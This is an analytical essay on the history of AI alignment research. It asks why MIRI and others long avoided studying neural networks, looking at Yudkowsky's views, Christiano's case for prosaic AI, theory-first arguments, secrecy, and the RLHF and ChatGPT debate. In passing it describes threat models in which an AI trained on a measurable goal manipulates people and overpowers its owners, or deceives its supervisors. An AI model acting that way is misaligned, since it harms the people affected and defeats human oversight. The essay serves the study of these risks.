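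Leike's audience trained networks for a living, using Google's computers, and were unconvinced in 2019, so a mathematician at a small non-profit can hardly be blamed for doubting in 2013. But they worked on the safety of neural networks anyway, which is evidence against doubt as an explanation of the delay. Someone can reject a six-year forecast and still think that deep learning will eventually lead to general AI, or that networks are worth studying for other reasons.

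Outsiders also had little chance to read the other side's best arguments. According to Ngo, Amodei wrote a long document in about 2018 setting out what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, but never released it. Richard Sutton made a similar case publicly in his essay on the "bitter lesson", as did the pseudonymous writer Gwern in an essay on the "scaling hypothesis". Both argued that general methods using a great deal of computation tend to beat methods that depend on human insight.

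### What Yudkowsky thought of neural networks

Yudkowsky's opinion matters more than most because he had set MIRI's direction. People still argue over whether he thought neural networks would never produce general AI, or that they might produce it but nobody could make it safe. The first view would have given him a reason to ignore neural networks, but if he held the second, he needed some other reason to study anything else.

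He was certainly unfriendly to neural networks in his 2008 blog posts. He mocked people outside AI for presenting them as a revolutionary idea when they were thirty years old and had not yet produced general intelligence. He wrote that a trained network resembled a biological brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and added in a comment, "I'm no fan of neurons".

But he also wrote that thirty years without success didn't justify any conclusion by itself. He was just as dismissive of the older approach to AI, in which programmers write down knowledge and rules of logic by hand. He thought this approach would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He did admire a robot controlled by a network of about 20 artificial neurons, each with its own name and equation, because its builders knew exactly how it worked.

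In a longer essay on safety from the same year, Yudkowsky objected that a neural network's users can't tell how it reaches its decisions, and that nobody can easily change this. His "nightmare scenario" was that researchers would accumulate powerful techniques, such as neural networks, that could be combined into an unfriendly AI, but not into a friendly one without redoing thirty years of work. This fear makes little sense unless he thought such techniques might succeed.

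His defenders cite passages like these to argue that in the blog posts he was attacking the bad argument that a program which shares one feature with the brain will also share its intelligence. On this reading, he always objected to networks mainly because they were opaque, and he was wrong only about how soon they would succeed.

Yudkowsky's critics argue that someone who expected neural networks to succeed would hardly have filled several posts with jokes about people who pinned their hopes on them. One defender replied that if he had seen the potential of modern networks, he would probably have kept it out of his public writing for safety reasons. A critic answered that he could then have said nothing. He could also have published a coded version of his prediction and revealed it later, but there is no sign that he did.

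Someone at MIRI has since conceded much of the critics' case, writing that before the rise of deep learning, Yudkowsky did not predict that neural networks would be a big deal. He expected milestones such as mastering Go to be reached by some approach that was neither neural networks nor hand-written logic. But the same comment also gives the safety reason, which is that MIRI thought nobody could reliably align systems built with deep learning. It therefore tried to invent a kind of AI that people could align, though it expected to fail. Yudkowsky seems to have held both doubts, and the essay shows that he didn't invent the one about safety afterwards as an excuse.

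A remark that Yudkowsky supposedly made on Facebook is much weaker evidence. A forum user recalled him saying that deep learning was not the royal road to general AI and that symbolic AI, the approach based on logic and rules, was more likely to succeed. The user dated the exchange to 2015 or 2016 in one comment and to about 2017 in another. In January 2026, after looking up the old comments, the user added a note that some important details were wrong and that readers should treat the recollection as unreliable. The remark would also be odd given what Yudkowsky had written about logical AI in 2008.

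The 2013 transcript is better evidence, because the participants were discussing what MIRI should do. Muehlhauser, then its director, said the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. He compared MIRI's approach to designing an autopilot, where engineers choose a different architecture from the start because they need guarantees about how it will behave.

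In 2013, a year after AlexNet, MIRI's director, Muehlhauser, thought that a system built largely from machine learning would probably be the quickest way to general AI. MIRI kept to mathematics because it wanted a safer architecture. This weakens the defense that MIRI had reasonable doubts about deep learning. Machine learning included much besides neural networks at the time, so Muehlhauser may not have had deep learning in mind, but he can't have ignored machine learning as a whole because he thought it wouldn't work.

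At the meeting, Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about machine learning as a component. Amodei asked whether he would put an opaque visual network inside a friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" to, as long as the learning algorithm was well understood and the network supplied information without deciding what to do. He was much more worried about running the same algorithms on a vastly larger computer, and gloomy about trying to make a whole AI system safe after somebody had built it without regard to safety.

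Steinhardt disagreed. He thought the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add it. If he was right, it made sense to work on making ordinary machine learning systems safer, even for someone who preferred a different architecture.

Yudkowsky gave up his doubts about scale slowly. In a later written discussion with Ngo about what the GPT models had shown, he credited Amodei with something like an advance prediction. But he was not persuaded that the same design would match human performance with 3 × 10^14 weights, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has. Ngo asked whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it became general, and Yudkowsky could not think of any in particular.

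In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the interviewer Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone beyond what he had thought this kind of network could do, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. In a TED talk the same year, he guessed that an AI smarter than humanity was "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" away.

### Christiano's case for prosaic AI

Paul Christiano argued in November 2016 that researchers should plan for deep learning to lead to general AI even if they thought it probably wouldn't. He used "prosaic AI" to mean general AI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. At the time, that roughly meant running existing learning algorithms with much more computing power. He put the chance of someone building prosaic AI at more than 10%, and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

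He worried about a system trained by reinforcement learning to pursue something easy to measure, such as an automated company that maximizes its profit. It might begin by making cheaper goods, but a more capable version could also manipulate people and influence governments, and eventually become more powerful than its owners or the police. Researchers knew how to train a system to get a high score, but had no comparable way to train it to do what people wanted.

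Christiano had several reasons for giving this possibility so much attention:

- If prosaic AI was possible at all, there was a significant chance that somebody would build it within 10 to 20 years. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived in the next 15 years as it would be if AI arrived later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then.
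- An AI that did need a new idea would probably still use many of the same techniques, so some of the work would carry over.
- Researchers could already write down programs that might become general AI with enough computing power and adjustment, so they had something definite to think about.

Waiting for the details would not help as much as it seemed, he argued. Suppose that a safety method has to fit the design of the AI, and that the likeliest design has a 25% chance of being the right one. A researcher who bets on it now gets, on average, a quarter of the benefit she would get if she knew the design. So knowing in advance makes her first hours of work at most four times as valuable:

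1 ÷ 0.25 = 4

He argued that some people at MIRI were too confident that nobody could make prosaic AI safe. They would have to rule out every possible method, and their arguments were nowhere near rigorous enough to do that. If they were right, he thought it was important to prove it, because governments and companies would then have to coordinate to avoid building such an AI.

Christiano thought in 2016 that even in 1990, someone asked for a concrete way that general AI might work could easily have given a 10–20% probability to what he called prosaic AI. On his account, safety researchers in 2012 could have had serious doubts about deep learning and still had good reason to study it.

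But Christiano thought that the alignment methods he liked best were so undeveloped that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run, so he was not telling people to start training networks. A field that accepted his argument in 2012 might have written different theoretical papers and still not have run any experiments.

### How many researchers should have studied neural networks

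Christiano's argument can be turned into a rough calculation. Let *p* be the chance that deep learning is enough for general AI, and *x* the share of researchers who study it. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people on a problem adds the same amount of value, so that the first few researchers matter most. Let *w* be how much more the work matters if deep learning is enough than if it isn't. The field then does best by choosing the *x* that maximizes

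p × w × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)

which gives

x = pw ÷ (pw + 1 − p)

The table shows the best share for a few values.

| Chance that deep learning is enough | Work matters equally either way (*w* = 1) | Three times as much (*w* = 3) | Ten times as much (*w* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | 81% |

The last column shows the highest shares that Christiano's guess about urgency could support. A *w* of 10 would be right only if deep learning led to general AI within 15 years or not at all, and every other approach took longer. MIRI also meant its mathematics to apply to any AI design, and the shares are too high to the extent that this work would have helped with neural networks.

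On these assumptions, doubt justifies giving deep learning a small share of researchers, but never none. In a field this small, however, a small share can round to zero people. Soares said that MIRI had only three researchers in 2014, so a 10% share would have been 0.3 people and a 30% share about one. By the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows, and the same shares would have been 0.7 and 2.1 people. Its staff then included one person with hands-on experience of machine learning, which is about right if deep learning had a 10% chance and there was no special urgency. If the chance was 30% and the work mattered three times as much, MIRI should have had about four.

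A defender of MIRI could question the assumption about the first few researchers. If three people have to work on the same problem to get anywhere, all of them should work on whichever problem has the higher expected value. At a 10% chance, none of them should study neural networks if the work has no special urgency, but all of them should if *w* is 10, because 0.1 × 10 is slightly more than 0.9. A small team could therefore reasonably have done no work on deep learning in 2013, but only if it also rejected the idea that an early arrival made the work much more urgent.

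Reasonable doubt is a good defence of individual researchers in those years, and a fairly good one of a team as small as MIRI's in 2014. As the number of researchers grew, it became a weaker defence of the field as a whole. It also doesn't match the reasons MIRI's leaders gave in 2013, which were mostly about safety.

### The doubts that remain in 2026

*What just happened?* treats the intuition behind prosaic AI as vindicated, because the world has moved much closer to general AI without researchers learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo adds that Leike and Amodei were right about the direction of progress but expected general AI too soon, since both thought it would exist by now. The sceptics at Leike's presentation were right to doubt his date, even though AI then progressed faster than almost anyone had expected.

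Some people still doubt that the current approach will lead to general AI. A December 2025 essay, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, collects their arguments for readers in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement closely connected with AI safety. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, had said that the age of scaling was over and that progress would again depend on fundamental research. He thought neural networks generalized too poorly. The essay also cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to general AI. Models have improved considerably since then.

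Most of these doubts are about whether larger networks are enough by themselves. A safety researcher who agrees with Sutskever still has a reason to study neural networks, because the missing idea may well be an addition to them. To justify ignoring neural networks in 2013, a researcher would have needed the much stronger belief that general AI would probably have little in common with them.

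## The case for theory first

A researcher in 2013 could have expected deep learning to succeed and still left it alone, because plenty of other people were already studying it. On this account the early researchers saw neural networks perfectly well and decided that their own time was better spent elsewhere. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies and universities would study neural networks whether or not safety researchers joined them.
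2. Hardly anyone was working on the theory of safe AI, and theory takes decades, so somebody had to start early.
3. The people available were good at mathematics.
4. Therefore they would do the most good by working on theory.

MIRI published most of this argument itself. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave four criteria for choosing problems. Researchers had to be able to make progress on the problem immediately. It had to be "uncrowded", meaning that few people were working on it and ordinary AI research might not solve it. Solving it had to help specifically with making AI safe, and it had to be a problem that people couldn't safely leave to an early AI. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification (proving that a program meets its specification) absolutely crucial, but left it out, mainly because an active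 community was already studying it.

The following year, Soares explained how MIRI found such problems (MIRI 2015). He asked what researchers would still be unable to do if the task were far easier. His example was a computer the size of Jupiter that is meant to make as much diamond as possible. Soares knew in principle how to write a program for a simpler goal, getting a high score from an indestructible box that asks questions about pictures. The program would treat every possible program, up to some length, as a theory of how the box works, and discard the theories that didn't match its observations. It would then give the answers that the remaining theories predicted would score highest, with simpler theories counting for more.

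Unlike that program, a program built to make diamond has to examine the contents of its theories. It must find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, estimate how much diamond they form, and still be able to do both after it discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even for a computer with unlimited computing power.

Soares wanted MIRI to work on problems like the diamond maker, which nobody could solve even in principle. He described deep learning as a powerful tool for problems that researchers could already solve in principle but not in practice. It therefore failed his test for a reason unrelated to crowding. Researchers who imagine having unlimited computing power have little reason to think about neural networks, which are valuable because they get good answers from limited computing power. Soares also described an AI that models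 the world, predicts the results of its plans and ranks the outcomes, which is close to the maximizer in the framing explanation. MIRI may have chosen deliberately, but the picture of AI as a maximizer helped define its options.

### Two researchers and two tasks

The third premise is about comparative advantage, the idea that people should do the work that requires them to give up the least other work. Suppose a field consists of a mathematician and an engineer, who can each spend a year on theory or on safety experiments with neural networks. The numbers are invented.

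| | Theory results per year | Experiments per year | Theory results given up for each experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Engineer | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |

The engineer is better at both tasks, but the mathematician should still do the theory. That way they produce four theory results and six experiments a year. If they swap, they produce five theory results and one experiment.

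If the engineer instead works at a company and spends the year making networks more powerful, the field has four theory results and no experiments. The mathematician should then switch if one experiment is worth more than four theory results, which is quite possible when nobody has done any experiments. With practice, she would also give up less theory for each experiment. If a year's training would let her do three experiments a year, each would take the place of only 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3, theory results.

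Being good at mathematics is a reason to do theory only if someone else is doing the experiments or the experiments aren't worth much. MIRI's researchers had a comparative advantage in mathematics partly because of how MIRI recruited them.

### Whether industry was doing the safety work

MIRI wrote in 2015 that many AI researchers were building tools to make neural networks more transparent, and that many more were looking for a theory of why deep learning worked. The early work on image networks shows that this was true.

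But very few of them were trying to prevent a catastrophe, and companies still employed only a handful of safety researchers at the end of 2016. Almost nobody was running experiments on questions such as whether an agent trained on rewards would resist correction.

The first premise is therefore true of neural networks in general but mostly false of their long-term safety. Decision theory was arguably more crowded, given how much related academic work Muehlhauser had found. Soares and Fallenstein also admitted that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded more like general AI theory than safety research. If MIRI had counted only the people working on the safety of neural networks, its own criterion would have favoured the subject.

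MIRI could reply that it was predicting that companies would study safety once networks became useful, because they need their products to work. Companies did form safety teams in 2016, but partly by hiring people from MIRI and FHI. If more of those people had reasoned as MIRI did, industry might have started safety work later.

### Whether theory could help without real systems

Soares defended theoretical work with examples from history. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a program could in principle play perfect chess by searching a tree of possible moves. By Soares's count, Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world champion, came 46 years after Shannon's paper. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church likewise worked out a theory of computation before anyone had a modern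 computer. Soares thought MIRI's problems were similar and might also take decades.

Critics have other examples, in which engineering came before theory. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer about a century before Turing's work, and Konrad Zuse later built a working one for practical purposes, possibly without having heard of Turing. Steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics, although James Watt's improved engine owed a good deal to Joseph Black's research on heat. Because theory has only sometimes come first, these cases can't settle what to do about AI. Soares's examples are also all successes, so they don't show how often an early theory turns out to be useless.

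Soares and Fallenstein accepted that their work might prove irrelevant, but thought it riskier not to prepare. They also had a narrower reason for doing theory first. Engineers could build a powerful AI out of tricks they didn't fully understand, but Soares and Fallenstein thought it unlikely that anyone could then make it safe.

A contemporary critic thought MIRI should start with a much smaller problem, such as recommendation engines. He wrote that one somewhere inside Google or Facebook was showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. If researchers could build one that respected its creators' values, he argued, it would help people immediately and might teach researchers something about larger systems. He thought theory and practice usually advance together, so MIRI should bring engineers into its programme. He expected general AI within 10 to 15 years and doubted that a theory would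 be of any use until it was nearly complete.

The researcher who answered him was doing work for MIRI while taking a master's degree in AI. The researcher agreed that a small experiment in learning people's values would be worth discussing, and said that experience with practical systems already informed much of this work. But the researcher thought it was hard to say much about how to make a real AI safe before knowing how to do it with unlimited computing power. A method that worked for a weak system might also fail for a superintelligent one, which would have to make decisions unlike any in its training data.

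The critic's project would have been a fair test of whether early experiments could help. It didn't require general AI, and recommendation engines were already in use. It would also have given a small group some practice with machine learning, which MIRI lacked.

### Dewey's assessment

In 2017, Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy wrote the most careful outside assessment of MIRI's programme. He looked at the part MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which aimed at a complete description of ideal reasoning and decision-making from first principles. This work included decision theory and logical uncertainty.

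Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research, and weren't satisfied with most of the results. He found a fairly simple version most convincing. People may be unable to correct an advanced AI once it is capable enough. If its designers have no satisfactory account of how it should reason, they will probably make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic. They should therefore understand what they are doing before they build it.

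He agreed with much of this, including the claim that existing theories of ideal reasoning were inadequate. But he doubted that MIRI's research would supply what was missing, and gave rough probabilities:

| Question | Dewey's estimate |
|---|---|
| Will the theory apply to early advanced AI? | about 25% |
| Would a mature version help significantly if researchers did little other safety work? | about 20% |
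| Would it help significantly, given the other work they could do? | about 10% |

Dewey's first figure was low because he knew of no one who had used a complete description of this kind to design a real AI system or fix a problem in one. The best-known such description was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought MIRI was claiming much more than inspiration for its own theory.

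The last figure was lower still because he preferred another approach, based largely on Paul Christiano's ideas. Developers would train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrated or approved of, and to check with them when it was unsure. The AI wouldn't need a perfect understanding of human values, because even with a vague idea of what people want, it could guess that they don't want to be killed and would ask before doing anything drastic. Dewey thought this approach fitted well with existing machine learning, and that earlier, weaker systems would probably reveal many of the problems.

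In reply, Soares wrote that MIRI didn't expect each piece of theory to prevent a particular accident. It worked on logical uncertainty because any AI that reasons about the physical world will have to deal with it, and designers who understand it will need to guess less. He compared the mistakes he feared to a minor decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text. That decision was still causing security flaws decades later.

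Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had examined it. He estimated that MIRI's had received at least ten times as much online discussion. That is a good reason to distrust Dewey's last figure, but not his first, which was about MIRI's theory alone.

Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of this research, partly because other AI researchers and funders were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was about the right size. He thus accepted much of the theory-first argument even at a 10% chance of success, but for one small group in a growing field. In 2014, MIRI had been doing most of the field's technical work. It is much easier to justify putting a small part of a field's technical effort into research with a 10% chance of success than nearly all of it.

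### Later critics and defenders

In 2022, advocates of what they called pragmatic AI safety argued that deep learning is mostly engineering. Researchers make progress by trying many things and measuring the results, and often can't explain even afterwards why a method works. The advocates compared safety theorists to the computer vision researchers who had treated vision as applied mathematics in the 1980s. They wrote that someone who wants a robot to deliver the mail shouldn't begin with differential geometry. Many of the vision researchers were extremely clever, but they didn't solve vision because it wasn't a problem in applied mathematics.

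Their account of machine learning also partly excuses MIRI. They describe how new methods replace old ones, as AlexNet did in computer vision, and find it very hard to imagine a safety technique from the late 2000s that would still be useful. People and datasets could have lasted, however. If more researchers had worked on safety in 2009, there would have been more professors to teach it in 2022. On this view, an experiment in 2013 would have been worth doing mainly for the researchers it trained.

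They also noticed that mathematically minded researchers often do badly at deep learning because they dislike relying on vague intuitions. This supports the third premise, at least for people who had already spent years on theory. It's less relevant to a programmer like Soares, who was choosing what to learn.

David Manheim defended mathematical safety research after work on language models had taken over most of the field. He argued that theorists first identified many of the problems that machine learning researchers now study. He also argued that nobody knows how long it will take to build superintelligence, and that methods that control a roughly human-level AI may fail on a much stronger one. He thought that people who were good at the mathematics would not all be equally good at experiments, and that language model safety was no longer especially short of money.

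By then the first premise was much closer to the truth, because many people were studying the safety of neural networks. Manheim was asking whether a large field should keep a few theorists. In 2013 the field was made up largely of theorists and philosophers, and the question was whether anyone in it should work on networks. His argument about the division of labour would have supported having some people do so.

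One observer who had expected neural networks to succeed thought MIRI's approach had very little chance of working, but that it was reasonable for at least one team to try it in case the people working on neural networks were wrong.

### Whether MIRI meant to build the AI itself

Starting with theory also makes sense if the theorists plan to write the AI themselves, because they can then choose a design they understand, and it hardly matters what industry is studying. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* and in his exchange with Ngo, Wei Dai says that MIRI planned to build the AI itself. The evidence for this is strong for the early years. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job was first to work out how to build a friendly AI and then to build one. He explained that someone had to do it and that "'Someone' is us."

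One commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years, doubted that building a friendly AI had been their main plan. After rereading some old discussions, he accepted that people had seriously argued for simply building one. He also thought MIRI might have moved closer to the idea during the four or five years when it kept its research confidential. Another commenter recalled that in about 2016 MIRI stopped aiming for an AI that would govern the world according to human values and began aiming for a more limited one that would carry out some task to make the world safer. According to a footnote in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai later changed his wording after discussing it with Jessica Taylor and another reader.

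By 2015, MIRI was describing its theory as something programmers would need when building an advanced AI of any design. This differs from Yudkowsky's explanation in the video, though both are reasons to work on much the same mathematics.

### Which reasons came first

The dates suggest that MIRI chose its work for one reason and later found a better one. Yudkowsky began work on his decision theory when few people in industry were interested in neural networks, so he can't have chosen it because industry was already working on them. In January 2013, Helm recommended mathematics because of the nature of the problem, not the number of people working on it. By the end of 2014, MIRI's strategy gave a prominent place to the criterion that a problem should be uncrowded.

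There is some evidence that MIRI took this criterion seriously once it had adopted it. MIRI left program verification to others, even though it would have suited a team of logicians. When Soares said in 2014 that MIRI had too few researchers to try several approaches, he was describing a constraint MIRI faced at the time, not defending a decision that had turned out badly.

MIRI's later behaviour fits the argument less well. It announced its machine learning agenda in 2016, when companies were hiring safety teams. If it had avoided neural networks because other people were studying them, it should have become even less interested in them that year. It had more staff by then, which may be why it could take on a second project. But the change suggests that crowding more likely helped MIRI choose among mathematical problems than led it to prefer mathematics to neural networks.

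## Fear of speeding up AI

Safety researchers might also have avoided neural networks for fear of improving them, even if they saw in 2012 how important AlexNet was. Companies and safety researchers both want AI that does what people ask, so each can often use the other's techniques. If AI becomes dangerous once its power gets too far ahead of anyone's ability to control it, a safety researcher who makes networks work better may bring about that danger sooner.

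### Why safety research might make AI more powerful

Soares explains the problem in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay others were citing by October 2023. He expects the inside of a trained network to be a mess, full of coincidences and shortcuts that happen to work. To aim such a network at a chosen goal, researchers first have to find out what it is doing. But the mess also makes the network inefficient and prone to errors, so anyone who untangles it can also make the network more capable.

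Soares guesses that the big gains in power would come before researchers learn to aim a network, because it is easier to notice a network doing something stupid. He says the same of plans to have AI systems do safety research, since they could help with capabilities research long before they could do safety research. Safety work would then always lag behind. He no longer thinks researchers can finish it before powerful AI arrives, barring some uncharacteristically impressive theory, and he would rather the world stopped building more powerful AI.

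Safety research can also speed up AI without teaching anyone how networks work. A technique that makes a product more pleasant to use brings in customers, investors and new researchers, and most of those researchers will work on making AI more powerful.

One reader of the essay drew the opposite lesson from the Wright brothers, who in a popular version of their story worked out steering first while rivals put engines in their aeroplanes and crashed. The reader replied that the brothers had put great effort into making their gliders fly well, and solved steering quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. If AI is similar, researchers who refuse to improve networks also delay the point at which anyone can learn to control them.

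### Early signs of the worry

Yudkowsky worried in 2008 that researchers would accumulate techniques that suited unfriendly AI better than friendly AI. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) applied a similar idea to the whole economy ("FAI" is friendly AI). *Economic growth and parallelization of work* summarizes his argument that a fast-growing economy helps unfriendly AI more than friendly AI because it supplies more people and computers. He reasoned that extra people speed up safety research less than ordinary AI research, since safety research depends more on insights that build on one another, and that unfriendly AI benefits more from computing power.

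He posted this in June 2013, about eight months after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. But he was discussing economic growth, not whether safety researchers should train neural networks.

A commenter on the post did apply the idea to the choice of research. The commenter argued that work on giving an AI human values would be less useful to someone building an unfriendly AI than work on making sure that an AI keeps its goals when it rewrites itself, and that this was one reason to put the values problem first. The second problem, stable self-improvement, was one that MIRI's mathematicians were working on, so the worry counted against some of MIRI's own mathematics.

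MIRI evidently had similar worries about its theories. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as saying that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Salamon said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier work.

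These checks are good evidence that MIRI feared speeding up AI well before 2018, but because MIRI was checking the mathematics, they are poor evidence that this fear led it to choose mathematics over neural networks. For fear to explain that choice, MIRI would also have had to think that experiments on networks were riskier. In 2014 it did say that it preferred problems whose solutions would help specifically with safety, but its leaders' recorded objections to machine learning in 2013 were about how hard it would be to make such systems safe.

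MIRI's behaviour doesn't suggest a strong fear of deep learning either. Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to a wealthy investor, and MIRI announced its own machine learning agenda in 2016.

Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that the aim of advancing safety faster than capabilities did little to guide MIRI at first. He cites Soares's account of how MIRI chose its problems in 2015, and a 2018 dialogue in which Yudkowsky's stand-in keeps warning people not to look for direct applications of MIRI's research. Ngo thinks the aim became much more important as effective altruists, who tend to justify research by its expected consequences, gained influence in the field. Two documents are not much evidence about a whole organization, but what MIRI did in those years is consistent with Ngo's claim.

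### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit for safety. Fear of speeding up AI was one reason, but Soares also thought that MIRI would make faster progress if its researchers spent less time explaining half-formed ideas, which few outsiders had any use for.

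He used two comparisons to explain why MIRI couldn't tell in advance which results were safe to share. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer, so that its users know how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a safety theory like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory alone doesn't enable a computer to recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. A theory of how to aim an AI could resemble either one, and it might take years to find out which.

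The worry also affected how MIRI's researchers thought. Many of them, including Soares, noticed that they flinched away from new ideas if they hadn't yet considered whether those ideas might make AI more powerful. MIRI tried retreats where everyone agreed not to share anything outside the room, and researchers reported that they could think more freely there.

Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outsiders. He wrote that these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 MIRI had more money and felt less need to publicize the dangers of AI. So MIRI may well have worried about speeding up AI for years, but until then it had thought this less important than attracting donors and recruits.

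MIRI still pursued practical work under the policy. In the same announcement, Soares invited software engineers to join new projects that involved writing and experimenting with programs. One aim was to find an alternative to the way people train neural networks. He explained that MIRI expected a general AI built on principles similar to those of existing systems to be too opaque to align, so it wasn't trying to make those systems more robust. Even when MIRI was worried enough to stop publishing, the reason it gave for not working on ordinary neural networks was that it didn't think the work would succeed.

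### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The dispute over ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is the best test of whether the fear of speeding up AI was justified. OpenAI trained it using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Paul Christiano and his colleagues had developed RLHF as safety research, beginning with a 2017 experiment on simple tasks. In January 2023, two months after its launch, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a faster-growing consumer internet application.

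Ngo argues that safety researchers did much of the work behind ChatGPT. Its direct predecessor was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who was working on WebGPT in 2021, presented it partly as a safety project because a model that can look things up may be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined him. A researcher from around that team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving led work on Sparrow, another chatbot trained with RLHF. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying of that project, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

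Ngo complains that people who promised to put safety ahead of capabilities did the opposite and that nobody held them to account, though he isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF shortly after ChatGPT's launch. He thought researchers would find it hard to study more difficult problems, such as an AI that deceives its supervisors, before someone had tried the basic method and seen how it failed. He also thought that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered to them. He later added a guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress in that period by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful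 AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who had been arguing for two years that RLHF would make AI easier to sell, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He considered RLHF almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano replied that the underlying model was also much stronger, that ChatGPT was far easier for the public to use, and that most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training the model to imitate good dialogues instead would have had a very similar effect.

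Each side could point to some evidence:

| Comparison | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI models from 2022, the first trained to imitate highly rated answers and the second with RLHF | Christiano had seen a real but modest improvement | The models may have differed in other ways, and the first also depended on human ratings |
| A small InstructGPT model and a GPT-3 model over 100 times its size, which Ngo says had learned from example answers | Raters preferred the small model, which had RLHF | The training may have taught the small model to please those particular raters |
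| ChatGPT and Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Ngo says had no RLHF | Sydney's answers were often unhinged | Habryka relied on an outsider's guess about its training, and Microsoft may simply have trained it badly |

None of these comparisons isolates RLHF's effect on ChatGPT's popularity. Together they suggest RLHF mattered more than Christiano allowed, mainly because a company needs a chatbot that rarely embarrasses it, and tests of average quality can miss rare but terrible answers.

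It is harder to say whether someone else would soon have done the same. Christiano thought Schulman would have, because Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if persuaded that it would speed up commercial AI. Ngo made a related point about OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Safety-minded researchers at each company could say that another would build such systems anyway, but the people they had in mind were mostly other safety-minded researchers.

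Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the size of the effect than one would expect from their argument. Both gave rough guesses in early 2023. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, out of a total for 2023 of between $200 billion and $500 billion. Christiano probably accepted that increase of 2–5%. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought general AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards general AI. Habryka also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks.

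Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety research had achieved nothing. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, as it does in most of science. He was right, but developing a technique sooner can matter for capabilities as well as safety. He accepted that any harm had to be weighed against the benefits.

### The argument from overhangs

Christiano also argued that holding back would have made later progress more sudden by leaving an "overhang", a stock of a resource, such as money or computing power, that people could apply to AI but haven't yet. If they all start using it at once, AI may improve faster than anyone can respond.

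Suppose no company could spend more than $100 billion on training one system. If the largest training runs already cost $10 billion when AI becomes dangerous, companies can increase their spending at most tenfold. If safety researchers have kept AI less useful, and the largest runs cost only $1 billion, companies can increase it a hundredfold. Christiano thought the world with $10 billion runs would be significantly better. He also expected researchers to do most of the effective safety work once they had systems close to the dangerous kind, so extra years before then would be worth less than they seemed. He compared making AI less useful to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes would be more painful and the public would oppose new ones.

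Ngo thinks the simplest view is that progress takes time, so people who start earlier get further. The overhang argument works only if something else eventually limits progress. Ngo complains that safety researchers used that argument to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, and each time assumed that the limit would be something they weren't speeding up.

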